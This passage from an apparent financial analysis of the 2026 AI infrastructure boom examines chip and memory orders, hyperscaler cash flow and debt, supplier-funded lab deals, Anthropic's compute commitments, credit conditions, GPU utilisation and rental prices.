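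Duplicate orders are harder to place for AI chips than they were for network equipment in 2000. Nvidia's customers can't order the same GPU from another supplier, and TSMC compares its customers' forecasts with its own estimate of the market. But a hyperscaler can order both Nvidia GPUs and its own custom chips for the same work. Announcements can also count the same chips twice. According to *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, the major projects that cloud companies, governments, businesses and model builders had announced by November 2025 came to about 5 million GPUs. A lab and the cloud company that hosts it may both have announced some of those GPUs.

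Over-ordering is most likely in memory, because buyers can approach SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron at once, and each buyer has a strong reason to secure supply before prices rise again. In The Transcript Desk's text, Baker describes Google negotiating with all three for agreements that would lock in very high prices for a long time. Nvidia's commitments to buy memory had reached $160 billion by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

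Much of the memory shortage is nevertheless physical. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and nearly four times in the newest generation. Memory makers have therefore moved wafers to HBM, leaving phone and computer makers short of supply. Ordinary memory prices then rose until it was at least as profitable as HBM, which reduced the incentive to make more HBM.

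A slump in phone and computer sales would free less memory for AI than it first appears. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a 25% fall in sales of those devices would free 7% of the year's memory supply, equal to nearly 80% of HBM demand in bits. But HBM needs three times as many wafers per bit, so the freed capacity could meet only about a quarter of the year's HBM demand. They forecast a fall of 10–15%, which memory makers had probably already planned for.

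The value of chip sales is a poor guide to how much has been built. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) cites an industry forecast that the world chip market will reach $1.51 trillion in 2026, up from almost $800 billion. TSMC's revenue is growing by only 44%, so higher prices, especially for memory, probably explain much of the increase. Memory prices fell quickly when the last shortage ended. If that happens again, buyers with long contracts could be paying far more than the market rate.

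The same article argues that bottlenecks delay evidence of whether the market has overbuilt. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers a GPU, not when its customer starts to use it. If power shortages leave GPUs in storage, Nvidia's revenue can keep rising while customers accumulate chips that will all come into use at about the same time. GPU rents would fall only then, after customers had ordered the next generation.

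### How firm the orders are

An order is stronger evidence of demand if cancelling it is expensive. Suppose a customer has ordered a GPU for $50,000, and falling rents cut its value to $42,000 before delivery. If the customer can cancel for free, it will. If it has paid a 20% deposit that it can't recover, it owes $40,000 more for a GPU worth $42,000, so it will go ahead. A contract that makes the customer pay in full whether or not it takes delivery is firmer still, but it doesn't protect the supplier if the customer goes bankrupt.

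Nvidia has long warned in its annual reports that it makes most sales through purchase orders, which customers can cancel or delay at short notice. The chip shortage discourages cancellation, because a customer that gives up its place in the queue may wait a long time for another. Customers lose that reason to keep their orders once supply catches up, which is when they are most likely to want to cancel.

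Smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses accounted for about 44% of Nvidia's data-centre sales in the October quarter, up from 31% a year earlier. They bought $47.5 billion of its products, almost three times as much as a year earlier, while hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion. Some of these smaller cloud companies and other businesses depend on borrowed money, so lenders can effectively cancel their orders by refusing to lend. Nvidia has also backed loans to AI start-ups that buy its chips. In *With Jensen Huang back as CEO* (Estrada, 2026), Columbia Business School professor Kathryn Harrigan says this makes it harder to judge what demand would be without that support.

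Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose 40% during the October quarter, from $279 billion to $390 billion, while its revenue grew 20%. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that its commitments to suppliers and customers totalled $540 billion. Kress told analysts that the company was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments and guarantees".

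Whether $390 billion in commitments is too much depends on next year's sales. If Nvidia's gross margin stays at the 71–72% it expects this quarter and revenue reaches $740 billion next year, its products would cost about $211 billion to make, and the commitments would cover 22 months of production. If revenue stays at this year's $424 billion, they would cover more than three years, and Nvidia might be left with parts for chips that newer ones had already replaced.

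Musk, who plans to build a rival source of chips, said in November that many of Nvidia's supply deals were handshakes with Huang (Tangermann, 2026, *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”*). Baker had said the same about Nvidia's arrangement with TSMC. An informal promise lets Nvidia reduce its orders more easily if demand falls, but it also leaves TSMC free to give the wafers to someone else. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned eleven days later, so investors have already had to consider how much of Nvidia's supply depends on him.

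A charge on the scale of Cisco's would hurt Nvidia less. Writing off a tenth of its supply commitments would cost Nvidia $39 billion, about half its operating income for the October quarter. Suppliers might fare worse, because they are building factories to meet those orders. A memory maker can keep a customer's deposit or sue for the balance, but it still has to find another buyer for the factory's output.

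## Who pays for the build-out: cash flow, debt and circular deals

Nvidia's order book depends partly on where its customers get their money. Baker was reassured that most of that money came from operating cash flow.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre that turns out to be worth $4 billion. If it paid out of profits, its shareholders lose $6 billion and the business carries on. If it borrowed $8 billion and has no other assets, it defaults. The lenders sell the data centre for $4 billion and lose the other $4 billion, and the shareholders lose their $2 billion.

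The total loss is $6 billion either way, but a default also brings a forced sale that can pull down other borrowers. Lenders who have lost money then charge everyone more or stop lending. Cash funding therefore makes a bust less harmful, but it doesn't make an overbuild less likely, since no lender can stop a company spending its own money.

### Whether operating cash flow still covers capex

The table shows operating cash flow, capex and the difference between them (free cash flow), in billions of dollars. The annual figures come from company accounts. Microsoft's are for calendar years, and Oracle's are for fiscal years ending in May.

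| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 84.9 − 48.1 = 36.8 | 115.9 − 77.7 = 38.2 | 139.5 − 128.3 = 11.2 | about 45.2 − 78.7 = −33.5 |
| Microsoft | 102.6 − 35.2 = 67.4 | 125.6 − 55.6 = 70.0 | 160.5 − 83.1 = 77.4 | free cash flow of 18.6 |
| Alphabet | 101.7 − 32.3 = 69.5 | 125.3 − 52.5 = 72.8 | 164.7 − 91.4 = 73.3 | 42.3 − 51.4 = −9.1 |
| Meta | 71.1 − 28.1 = 43.0 | 91.3 − 39.2 = 52.1 | 115.8 − 72.2 = 43.6 | 32.8 − 34.9 = −2.1 |
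| Oracle | 17.2 − 8.7 = 8.5 | 18.7 − 6.9 = 11.8 | 20.8 − 21.2 = −0.4 | – |

Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026) reports the third-quarter free cash flow figures. Adding capex back gives operating cash flow for Amazon and Alphabet. Microsoft reported capex of $45.2 billion, but that includes leased equipment and sites that it pays for later.

The four largest spenders used 40% of their operating cash flow for capex in 2023 and 65% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, their combined capex of just over $210 billion exceeded their operating cash flow by about $26 billion. Operating cash flow therefore still covered roughly seven-eighths of the spending, which is close to what Baker said in May. But the combined figure includes Microsoft's surplus, which Amazon can't use, and Amazon's operating cash flow covered only 57% of its capex.

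Free cash flow for a single quarter can mislead. Alphabet's was lowered by a $5.2 billion European fine and by building up stocks of TPUs, the AI chips it designs and has begun to sell. Microsoft's was higher than it would otherwise have been because late deliveries held its spending about $5 billion below plan. Full-year figures smooth out some of these effects. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' free cash flow over the year at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

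The fourth quarter is likely to be worse for some of them. To meet their guidance, Alphabet has to spend $63–73 billion and Meta $49–59 billion. If operating cash flow stayed at its third-quarter level, Alphabet would be $21–31 billion short and Meta $16–26 billion. Both companies usually earn more from advertising over the holidays, so the gaps will probably be smaller.

According to 界面新闻's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026), the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects the combined capex of six companies, the four above plus Oracle and SpaceX, to pass $1.3 trillion in 2027. It also expects their free cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

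Negative free cash flow is normal for a company that is building quickly, because it pays for data centres before customers pay to use them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan." Alphabet's shareholders were less confident, and its shares fell more than 12% on 29 October, the largest one-day fall since the company went public.

Free cash flow also leaves out some of the cost. When Amazon buys shares in an AI lab, it counts the money as an investment, not as capex. Leases on unfinished buildings and orders for future delivery don't appear either. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, almost six times its operating cash flow for 2025, and another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had yet to begin.

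### The move to debt

*Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin from January 2026 (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees), predicted that companies would have to shift from operating cash flow to debt to pay for the build-out. The largest technology companies had room to start borrowing more because they had long borrowed less than other firms. The bulletin also found rapid growth in private credit, meaning loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers. Private credit to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, close to 8% of all such loans, and the bulletin estimated that lending to these companies could reach $300–600 billion by 2030.

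Those loans are a loose measure of data-centre debt, because the bulletin counts loans to any borrower that its data provider classes under artificial intelligence, big data or cloud technology, including many software companies. The average loan was $169 million, about 2% of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus.

Private lenders charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate, compared with 6.1 points for other borrowers, so they seemed to regard AI companies as no riskier than the rest. Share prices, meanwhile, implied enormous profits. Aldasoro and colleagues concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating the returns.

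Lenders and shareholders could both have been right, though. A lender receives the same interest whether a company does well or extremely well, so a company with an ordinary chance of failure and a small chance of huge profits can have an average loan rate and a very high share price. The comparison is better evidence that lenders were charging nothing extra for uncertainty about AI than that either group was wrong.

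The economists thought the risks to the wider economy looked moderate, partly because AI investment, at about 1% of US GDP, was similar in size to the shale oil boom of the 2010s. Borrowing then grew much faster. By late October 2026, cloud companies and data-centre developers had sold nearly $368 billion of bonds that year, more than six times as much as in the same period of 2025. Amazon had become the world's fourth-largest bond issuer, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy.

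Adam Crook, a credit strategist at Goldman Sachs, used a wider definition and counted more than $575 billion of AI-related debt by early October, of which hyperscalers had issued only 40%. 董 reports Crook's estimate and the bond figures in *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债*.

Crook's count can be used to roughly test Baker's claim for the whole build-out. If the other 60% of the debt, about $345 billion, all paid for new capacity on top of the four hyperscalers' $730 billion of capex, total spending would be about $1.1 trillion, and operating cash flow would have paid for around 60% of it. The true share may be higher, because some of that debt refinanced older loans or overlapped with the hyperscalers' own spending. Still, "the vast majority" describes the hyperscalers' funding much better than that of the build-out as a whole.

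### Leases, separate companies and loans against chips

Technology companies can also get data centres without borrowing in their own name. Outside investors set up a company, called a special-purpose vehicle, which borrows money to buy buildings or chips. It leases them to the technology company and uses the rent to repay its lenders. The technology company may report the deal as a lease or a future commitment, or may not have to report it at all until the lease starts.

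Meta has used this approach for data centres in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It is providing 20% of the money, leaving other investors to supply about $33 billion. Its lease payments begin in 2028 and 2029. In October Oracle was negotiating with the investment firm Apollo and Goldman Sachs over a vehicle that would buy Nvidia chips and lease them to Oracle. According to 董, this was meant to spare Oracle from borrowing more itself. The Nvidia chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost $50–60 billion.

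A financing vehicle has borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes reported plans for two sets of senior notes ($6 billion and $25 billion), which the vehicle repays first, and $4.5 billion of junior notes. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, would compensate the senior lenders if the chips lost too much value. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that Broadcom had guaranteed $29 billion of the debt and that the details were spread across four companies' filings.

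If Anthropic stopped paying rent, the vehicle could lease the chips to another company, but if the chips earned less than the loan required, Broadcom would owe the senior lenders up to $29 billion. A total of the debts on Anthropic's and Google's balance sheets would leave out this liability.

Mark Habib, who leads S&P's work on digital infrastructure, said in October that hyperscalers might carry more AI-related debt than the public can see. He was referring to cases where a large company in effect guarantees a smaller one's project, as 财联社 and EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026) reported. S&P hadn't changed any ratings for this reason, but in July it had cut Oracle to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, citing heavy AI spending and an uncertain path to profit.

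The BIS annual report warned that some borrowers may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender. It also noted that many data-centre leases let the tenant leave early, as Lichtenberg reports. These exit clauses protect hyperscalers by moving the risk of an overbuild to developers and their lenders.

Neoclouds carry more of that risk than anyone. They typically borrow against their GPUs and the contracts to rent them out, which works as long as the contracts last as long as the debts. CoreWeave, which has $72 billion of liabilities, signs data-centre leases of 15 years or more but rents the computing to Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for shorter terms, as Parekh points out. A neocloud that leased a building for 15 years at $1 billion a year, with a customer for only the first five, would owe $10 billion of rent with no contracted income to cover it. Some investors compare CoreWeave with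 the office-rental company WeWork, which had a similar mismatch and failed. CoreWeave rejects the comparison.

Other builders have signed contracts that they don't yet have the money to fulfil. SB Energy, which SoftBank controls, has $430 billion of contracted revenue, mostly from OpenAI, but needs $174 billion of capital to earn it and hasn't completed a data centre. Nebius, another neocloud, has raised perhaps 20% of the $250 billion it needs for its planned five gigawatts.

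### Suppliers that invest in their customers

The AI labs need far more computing than they can pay for from revenue, so their suppliers have become some of their largest investors. The table lists the main deals, with the maximum amount for those that have several stages or conditions.

| Investor and supplier | Lab | Investment | What the lab agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | $8bn, then up to $25bn more from April 2026 | At least $110bn of cloud services |
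| Google | Anthropic | A stake it has built up since 2023 | At least $121bn of cloud services |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $5bn and $10bn, November 2025 | $30bn of Microsoft's cloud services, which run on Nvidia chips |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | A stake of about 27%, as of October 2025 | $250bn of cloud services |
| Amazon | OpenAI | Up to $50bn, February 2026 | $138bn of cloud services |
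| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30bn, February 2026 | Nvidia systems |

Announced sums can shrink. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the lab installed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Five months later Nvidia committed $30 billion.

The table suggests that suppliers provide only part of the money that critics say is going round in a circle. Amazon will invest at most $33 billion in Anthropic and expects Anthropic to spend at least $110 billion with it. For OpenAI, the figures are $50 billion and $138 billion. Amazon is therefore funding around a third of what each lab will spend with it. The deals can inflate demand, but the labs have to get most of the money for their promised purchases from customers or other investors.

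Circular financing makes suppliers' results harder to interpret. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it all on that company's services, the cloud company receives no net cash but reports $10 billion of revenue and still owns the shares. It also gains or loses as the lab's valuation changes. Alphabet's net profit fell by about 25% in the third quarter, mainly because it reported losses on its shares in other companies.

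Lucent and Nortel also funded telecom start-ups, but they made loans, while most of the AI deals are share purchases. A lab that misses its targets doesn't have to repay its shareholders, so the investment itself can't force it into bankruptcy. The labs also have much more revenue than the telecom start-ups did, and the suppliers are larger. Lucent's commitments to its customers came to about a quarter of its annual sales, while Nvidia's investments in OpenAI and Anthropic are less than a tenth of the $424 billion in revenue it expects this year.

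Loan guarantees are closer to Lucent's financing of its customers. Broadcom's guarantee on one set of TPUs is larger than the total Lucent and Nortel had committed to customers by the end of 2000, about $21 billion in today's money. In October, Broadcom was arranging another $60 billion of debt for Anthropic's chips and, by one report, more than $50 billion for OpenAI's. Nvidia launched a $500 billion platform in August to finance computing. If Nvidia or Broadcom bears the losses when such borrowers default, it will have taken on Lucent's risk on a far larger scale.

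In November a TSMC subsidiary also bought shares in Anthropic, which uses chips that TSMC makes for Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Only months earlier, Wei had said that TSMC didn't invest in its customers or its customers' customers. The stake is too small to change TSMC's incentives much, but its caution about its customers' customers was one reason to trust its capacity decisions.

### Anthropic's future commitments

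Anthropic's commitments give the clearest view of what a lab has promised to spend, because the company had to list them when it prepared to go public. In May, Octagon AI counted more than $180 billion of commitments in announced deals. Anthropic's September prospectus put its computing bill at $518 billion (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Updates gave figures of $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*).

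The payments run until 2045, and Anthropic doesn't have to make all of them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) breaks down the early November total:

| Part of the $895.4 billion | Amount |
|---|---|
| Due by the end of September 2027 | $69.8bn |
| Due from October 2027 to the end of 2030 | $377.7bn |
| Due from 2031 to 2045 | about $448bn |
| Subject to conditions or termination rights, across all periods | $213.8bn |

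Anthropic's revenue was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter, so next year's commitments would take all of it, before wages and other costs. From late 2027 to 2030, the payments average about $116 billion a year. These commitments exclude another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed price.

Anthropic's commitments to Google and Amazon require minimum payments however little computing it uses, with some exceptions. Some others are much less binding. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, a deal worth up to $45 billion, but Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude* notes that either side can end it with 90 days' notice. That leaves Anthropic firmly committed to less than $4 billion at any time. It can also end a $45 billion deal with the neocloud Nscale if a project in West Virginia runs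 late.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that some suppliers may fail to deliver because they still need to raise money, find sites or get permits. Anthropic would then get less computing and owe less. The same $45 billion can therefore appear as a commitment in Anthropic's accounts, as future revenue in Nscale's and as a reason for Nvidia to order more wafers, even though it may never be spent.

### Tighter credit in autumn 2026

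By September, bond investors wanted a yield 1.15 percentage points above that of US government bonds to lend to AI companies, compared with 0.78 points for investment-grade companies as a whole, according to *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters story published by KSL. A BlackRock manager said that some companies with AA ratings were paying almost as much as companies with BBB ratings, which are several steps lower.

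The fund managers Reuters interviewed had too much of the same hyperscalers' debt, though they weren't worried about default. Many funds limit how much they lend to any one borrower, and some were near the limit after counting the vehicles that finance that borrower's data centres. Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to borrow a record $420 billion in 2027, 60% more than in 2026, so buyers had good reason to hold out for better terms.

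Riskier borrowers had a much harder time. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) reports that bonds CoreWeave sold in June at a yield of 9.675% yielded about 15% by mid-October. A five-year bond whose yield rose that much would lose about 18% of its price. CoreWeave's shares fell almost 25% in a week, and SB Energy put its planned share sale on hold. According to figures Parekh cites, worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September.

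That fall probably overstates the change, because a few enormous deals dominate the monthly totals. SpaceX alone sold $25 billion of bonds two weeks after its June share sale. In early October, companies were seeking more than $150 billion of chip financing in about a week, much of it from private lenders because public bond investors were willing to buy little more.

Investors also paid record prices to insure some AI companies' debt with credit-default swaps, which pay out if the borrower defaults. The price for Oracle reached 2.61% a year. If lenders expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, that price implies a 4.35% chance of default each year (2.61 ÷ 0.6), or about 20% over five years. The real chance is probably lower, because sellers of the swaps also charge for taking the risk. The same method gives Nvidia a chance of more than 7%, which is hard to believe for such a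 profitable company.

High oil prices, conflict in the Middle East and worries about French government debt also contributed to the tightening by pushing up interest rates generally, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds was back at 5.31%. In November investors fully expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again in December. JPMorgan forecast that defaults on leveraged loans, which usually have floating rates, would rise from 1.96% to 4.5% in 2027, but that defaults on high-yield bonds would barely move, from 2.63% to 2.75%, according to 智通财经. CoreWeave's bonds are high-yield. Many borrowers in the leveraged-loan market are software companies, and competition from AI could hurt them even if the data centres pay off.

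Shareholders were still willing to put up money. In October, Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion from shares and related securities, including $60 billion from a new class of non-voting shares (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*). The sale of those non-voting shares won't start before 2027. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom said they might buy $5 billion of the rest (IANS, 2026, *Meta outlines $95 billion AI financing plan*).

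Anthropic went public the next month in the largest share sale on record. It priced the shares at $83, above its planned range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The shares rose on their first day of trading, 19 November. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from the public sale, before fees, and another $26 billion from a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). The $117.6 billion would cover about 17 months of its computing commitments if it spent the money on nothing else.

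The suppliers provided 22% of that and outside investors provided the rest, which weakens the argument that AI labs depend on money from their own suppliers. Raising money by selling shares also reduces the danger of forced sales, because Anthropic's new shareholders will lose money if its plans fail but can't demand repayment.

### Whether tighter credit is a brake or a trigger

Parekh expects tighter credit to delay data centres and make their financing more careful, but not to stop construction. But higher borrowing costs do screen out weaker projects. Suppose the owner of the earlier $10 billion data centre, which needed $4 billion of revenue a year, borrows $8 billion. If the interest rate rises from 9.675% to 15%, yearly interest increases by $426 million, and the owner needs 11% more revenue to earn the same profit. A developer that can't charge customers 11% more should drop the project,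 and dropping such projects would prevent an overbuild.

Higher interest rates can discourage companies from starting new data centres. They don't reduce capacity at a centre already running on borrowed money, but they make default more likely. The same is true of half-finished projects, whose owners may need new loans to complete them. By autumn 2026 the build-out included many new plans and a great deal of old debt that companies had to refinance, so tighter credit could slow new construction and also trigger defaults.

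The build-out has slowed only a little so far. Fitzgerald found that the four hyperscalers kept their 2026 capex guidance almost unchanged in October, and all four indicated that they would spend more in 2027. Investors were still wary of the weaker borrowers. Scott (2026), in the *Foreign Policy Journal*, reported that CoreWeave's shares jumped 18% after its latest results but its bonds continued to show signs of stress. Bondholders gain less than shareholders from fast growth and mainly care whether the company can pay its debts.

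A neocloud failure would quickly affect chip suppliers. Nvidia's data-centre sales to smaller cloud companies and other businesses are $47.5 billion a quarter. If the buyers behind a quarter of those sales lost their funding, Nvidia would lose about $12 billion, roughly 10% of its quarterly revenue. Hyperscalers might buy the spare chips while supply is short, as AI companies did with the wafers that phone makers gave up. They would be less likely to if their own lenders were also pulling back.

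Construction firms further along the chain are financially weaker than the chip suppliers. The BIS calls their balance sheets "comparatively weak", and they would have few reserves to draw on if developers cancelled projects. Foundries and memory makers have more cash but longer lead times, so they could keep adding capacity for years after data-centre developers stopped.

Some of the financing vehicles that buy chips take short-term bank loans against leases of 15 to 19 years, so they will have to refinance between 2028 and 2032. TSMC's next fabs begin to open in 2028, so lenders will be deciding how much to lend against old chips while the supply of new ones is growing.

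## Whether the capacity is being used

Lenders who accept GPUs as collateral are relying on rental demand lasting for years. Baker also thought this boom differed from the last because every GPU was running at 100% utilisation in May 2026. But utilisation has several meanings, and the same fleet can be at 100% by one measure and below 20% by another.

### Four measures of use

Suppose a cloud company buys 10,000 GPUs. It installs 9,000 and keeps the other 1,000 in a warehouse until it has electricity for them. Customers rent all 9,000 installed GPUs, but their programs run 70% of the time, because the chips are sometimes idle for lack of data, under repair or between jobs. While a program runs, the chip performs 30% of its theoretical maximum calculations per second.

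| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Purchased chips that the company has installed | 90% |
| Installed chips that customers rent | 100% |
| Rented time during which a program is running | 70% |
| Theoretical computing power achieved while it runs | 30% |
| Theoretical output of all 10,000 chips (the four multiplied together) | 19% |

A data centre company can truthfully tell investors that customers have rented every GPU it has installed, even if those customers leave much of the capacity unused. The rental rate matters most to the owner, since customers pay by the hour whether or not they use the chips. Actual use matters for future demand, because customers who waste most of what they rent could do the same work with fewer chips.

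No one gets 100% of a chip's theoretical computing power, which assumes that the chip never waits for data. Waiting is especially common when a model writes text. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modelling AI hardware, gives the example of two Nvidia H100 GPUs running a model with 70 billion parameters. They read a prompt of 512 tokens (fragments of words) in about 72 milliseconds but take about 21 milliseconds to write each new token. Writing a token takes roughly 140 billion calculations, which the two chips could do in 0.07 milliseconds, so they are using 0.3% of their computing power. They spend the rest of the time fetching the model's parameters from memory. Operators reduce this waiting by writing for many users at once, since the chips then fetch the parameters only once for all of them. With 64 users, the chips could use about 22% of their computing power.

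Training usually uses more of a chip's capacity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that training on 128 H100s reached 558 trillion calculations per second per chip, or 56% of the theoretical peak. Larger runs lose more time to communication between chips. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the main training stage of a much bigger model reached 21% when running smoothly and 18% on average. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that xAI was at about 11% across roughly 500,000 GPUs, according to an internal memo. A researcher at a rival told the publication that most labs struggle to pass 40%. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* puts Meta and Google at 43–46% and says xAI is aiming for 50%.

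### What cluster studies have found

Chips can be scarce and underused at the same time. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, recorded the activity of 319 GPUs at a university every tenth of a second for ten days in autumn 2024. On average, 29% of the chips' computing units were busy. Yet the median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that needed one GPU and two days for jobs that needed several.

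The waste came largely from how researchers reserved the chips. Each job took whole GPUs, even though half of the single-GPU jobs used less than 5% of the computing units on average. About 80% of users' time estimates were wrong by more than a factor of two, which made it harder for the scheduling software to fill the gaps. Sheinberg and colleagues also found that the usual monitoring tool can show 100% utilisation when only one of a chip's 108 computing units is working, so a company can believe its GPUs are full when they are nearly idle.

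University clusters are a poor guide to commercial ones, because researchers run more short jobs and debugging sessions, as *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) points out. Commercial data also show considerable waste. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, examined 40 million job records that the Chinese company Alibaba released. In 52.7% of them, the job got a machine with enough GPUs but never became ready to run. That figure counts a job that fails within a minute the same as one that holds a GPU for a week, so it doesn't mean half of Alibaba's chips were idle. Zhang and Liao also cite a review that put GPU utilisation at Alibaba, Microsoft and other large operators at 25–50%.

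Memory use varies more. According to *Harvest* (2026), a cloud provider's GPUs used an average of 43% of their memory when running finished models, while half of the GPUs in a cluster for developing language models used more than 75%.

The lowest figure comes from Cast AI, which sells software that reduces such waste. *2026 State of Kubernetes Resource Optimization* (Gil, 2026) reports average GPU utilisation of 5% in the business clusters the company measured on Amazon, Microsoft and Google's clouds, before its software had made any changes. As TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* notes, these customers pay for about 20 times the capacity they use. The cloud companies earn real revenue from this rent but could lose some of it. A business at 5% could share its GPUs among more programs, reach 10% and cancel half its rentals without doing any less work.

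### Chips waiting for electricity

Amazon has some "dark GPUs", which *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) defines as chips that companies have bought but can't switch on or fully use. Baker's claim implies that there are none. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) cites internal emails seen by Business Insider, in which Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips in August and roughly $3 billion a month after that. Amazon put some of the racks in warehouses because its data centres had no power for them, and one of its teams complained that there was no clear forecast for installing them.

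The emails imply about $11 billion of deliveries from August to October, a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in almost the same three months. At the earlier estimate of $50,000 per GPU, that's about 220,000 chips. Many may have been stored only briefly, and Amazon hasn't disclosed how many racks it is storing or for how long. Its spokesperson called keeping hardware near a site until the power is ready "best business practice". Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that Amazon used to pay for equipment only after installing it, but now takes ownership earlier so that rivals can't get the chips first.

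Amazon's stored chips are idle because they lack electricity, whereas the dark fibre of the telecom boom lacked customers. Amazon could probably rent the chips out at once if it had the power to run them. Tom's Hardware reports that when xAI had more computing capacity than its chatbot's users needed, it handed Colossus 1, a cluster of more than 220,000 processors, to its rival Anthropic.

Sterling reports that Morgan Stanley expects US data centres to be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028, about 34% of what they need. Amazon has paid for housing in West Texas so that plumbers and electricians can live beside a site for the two or three years it takes to build.

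### GPU rents and data-centre vacancies

Stored chips earn no rent and add nothing to supply, so they help to keep rents high for everyone else's.

| Chip and date (2026) | Rent per GPU-hour | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| B200, January | $4.29 | Silicon Data spot index, year's low |
| B200, March | $6.11 | Same index, record |
| B200, mid-October | $6.01 | Same index |
| H100, mid-October | $2.74 | Transactions at neoclouds |
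| H100, mid-October | $3.53 | Median advertised price |
| B200, late November | $9.52 | "Implied" price |

The B200 is from Nvidia's Blackwell generation and the H100 is from the one before. Wallstreetcn reports the Silicon Data index. The H100 prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the last row comes from its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Advertised H100 rents were 29% above actual ones, so comparing one measure in spring with another in autumn can show a boom or slump that never happened. The B200's rental price probably didn't rise from $6 to $9.52 in six weeks.

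These rents are well above cost. If a GPU and its networking cost $50,000, Van Nieuwerburgh's cost shares imply about $23,500 more for the building and power equipment. Spreading the GPU and networking cost over five years and the rest over 15 gives about $11,600 a year. A 10% return adds $7,400, and electricity and staff might add $2,000. The owner therefore needs roughly $21,000 a year, or $2.40 an hour if customers rent the GPU all the time. At $6.01 an hour, the owner earns two and a half times as much. By that test there was no overbuild of powered GPUs in October 2026, although customers on long contracts usually pay less than the spot price.

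GPU rents can fall fast. In October 2024 Eugene Cheah, who runs an AI start-up, wrote that H100s were renting for about $2 an hour, down from $8 the year before. Demand for AI had grown a great deal over that year, but supply had caught up. The same percentage fall would take the B200 from $6.01 an hour to $1.50, well below the cost of owning it.

Vacancy rates suggest that data-centre space is scarce too. The property firm CBRE put vacancies in the main North American markets at a record low of 1.6% in the first half of 2025, and tenants had already leased about three-quarters of the space under construction. But a hall counts as occupied once a tenant signs the lease, even if there is no power for its racks. The rate also leaves out data centres that hyperscalers own.

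### Who pays for the computing

Cloud revenue grew much faster in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The revenue and growth rates in the table come from Yicai, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Cloud | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $46.0bn | 39% | $12.9bn |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2bn | 48% | $10.8bn |
| Google Cloud | $30.7bn | 103% | $15.6bn |

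AWS was growing at its fastest rate in almost five years, and Microsoft expected Azure's growth to reach 49–50% in the next quarter. Google's cloud figure includes sales of its TPUs, which bring in money once, whereas rented chips bring it in every month. Together, the three clouds were bringing in $39 billion more per quarter than a year earlier, or $157 billion more at an annual rate. Some of that increase came from ordinary computing, and their parent companies' capex in 2026 is more than three times the annualised increase.

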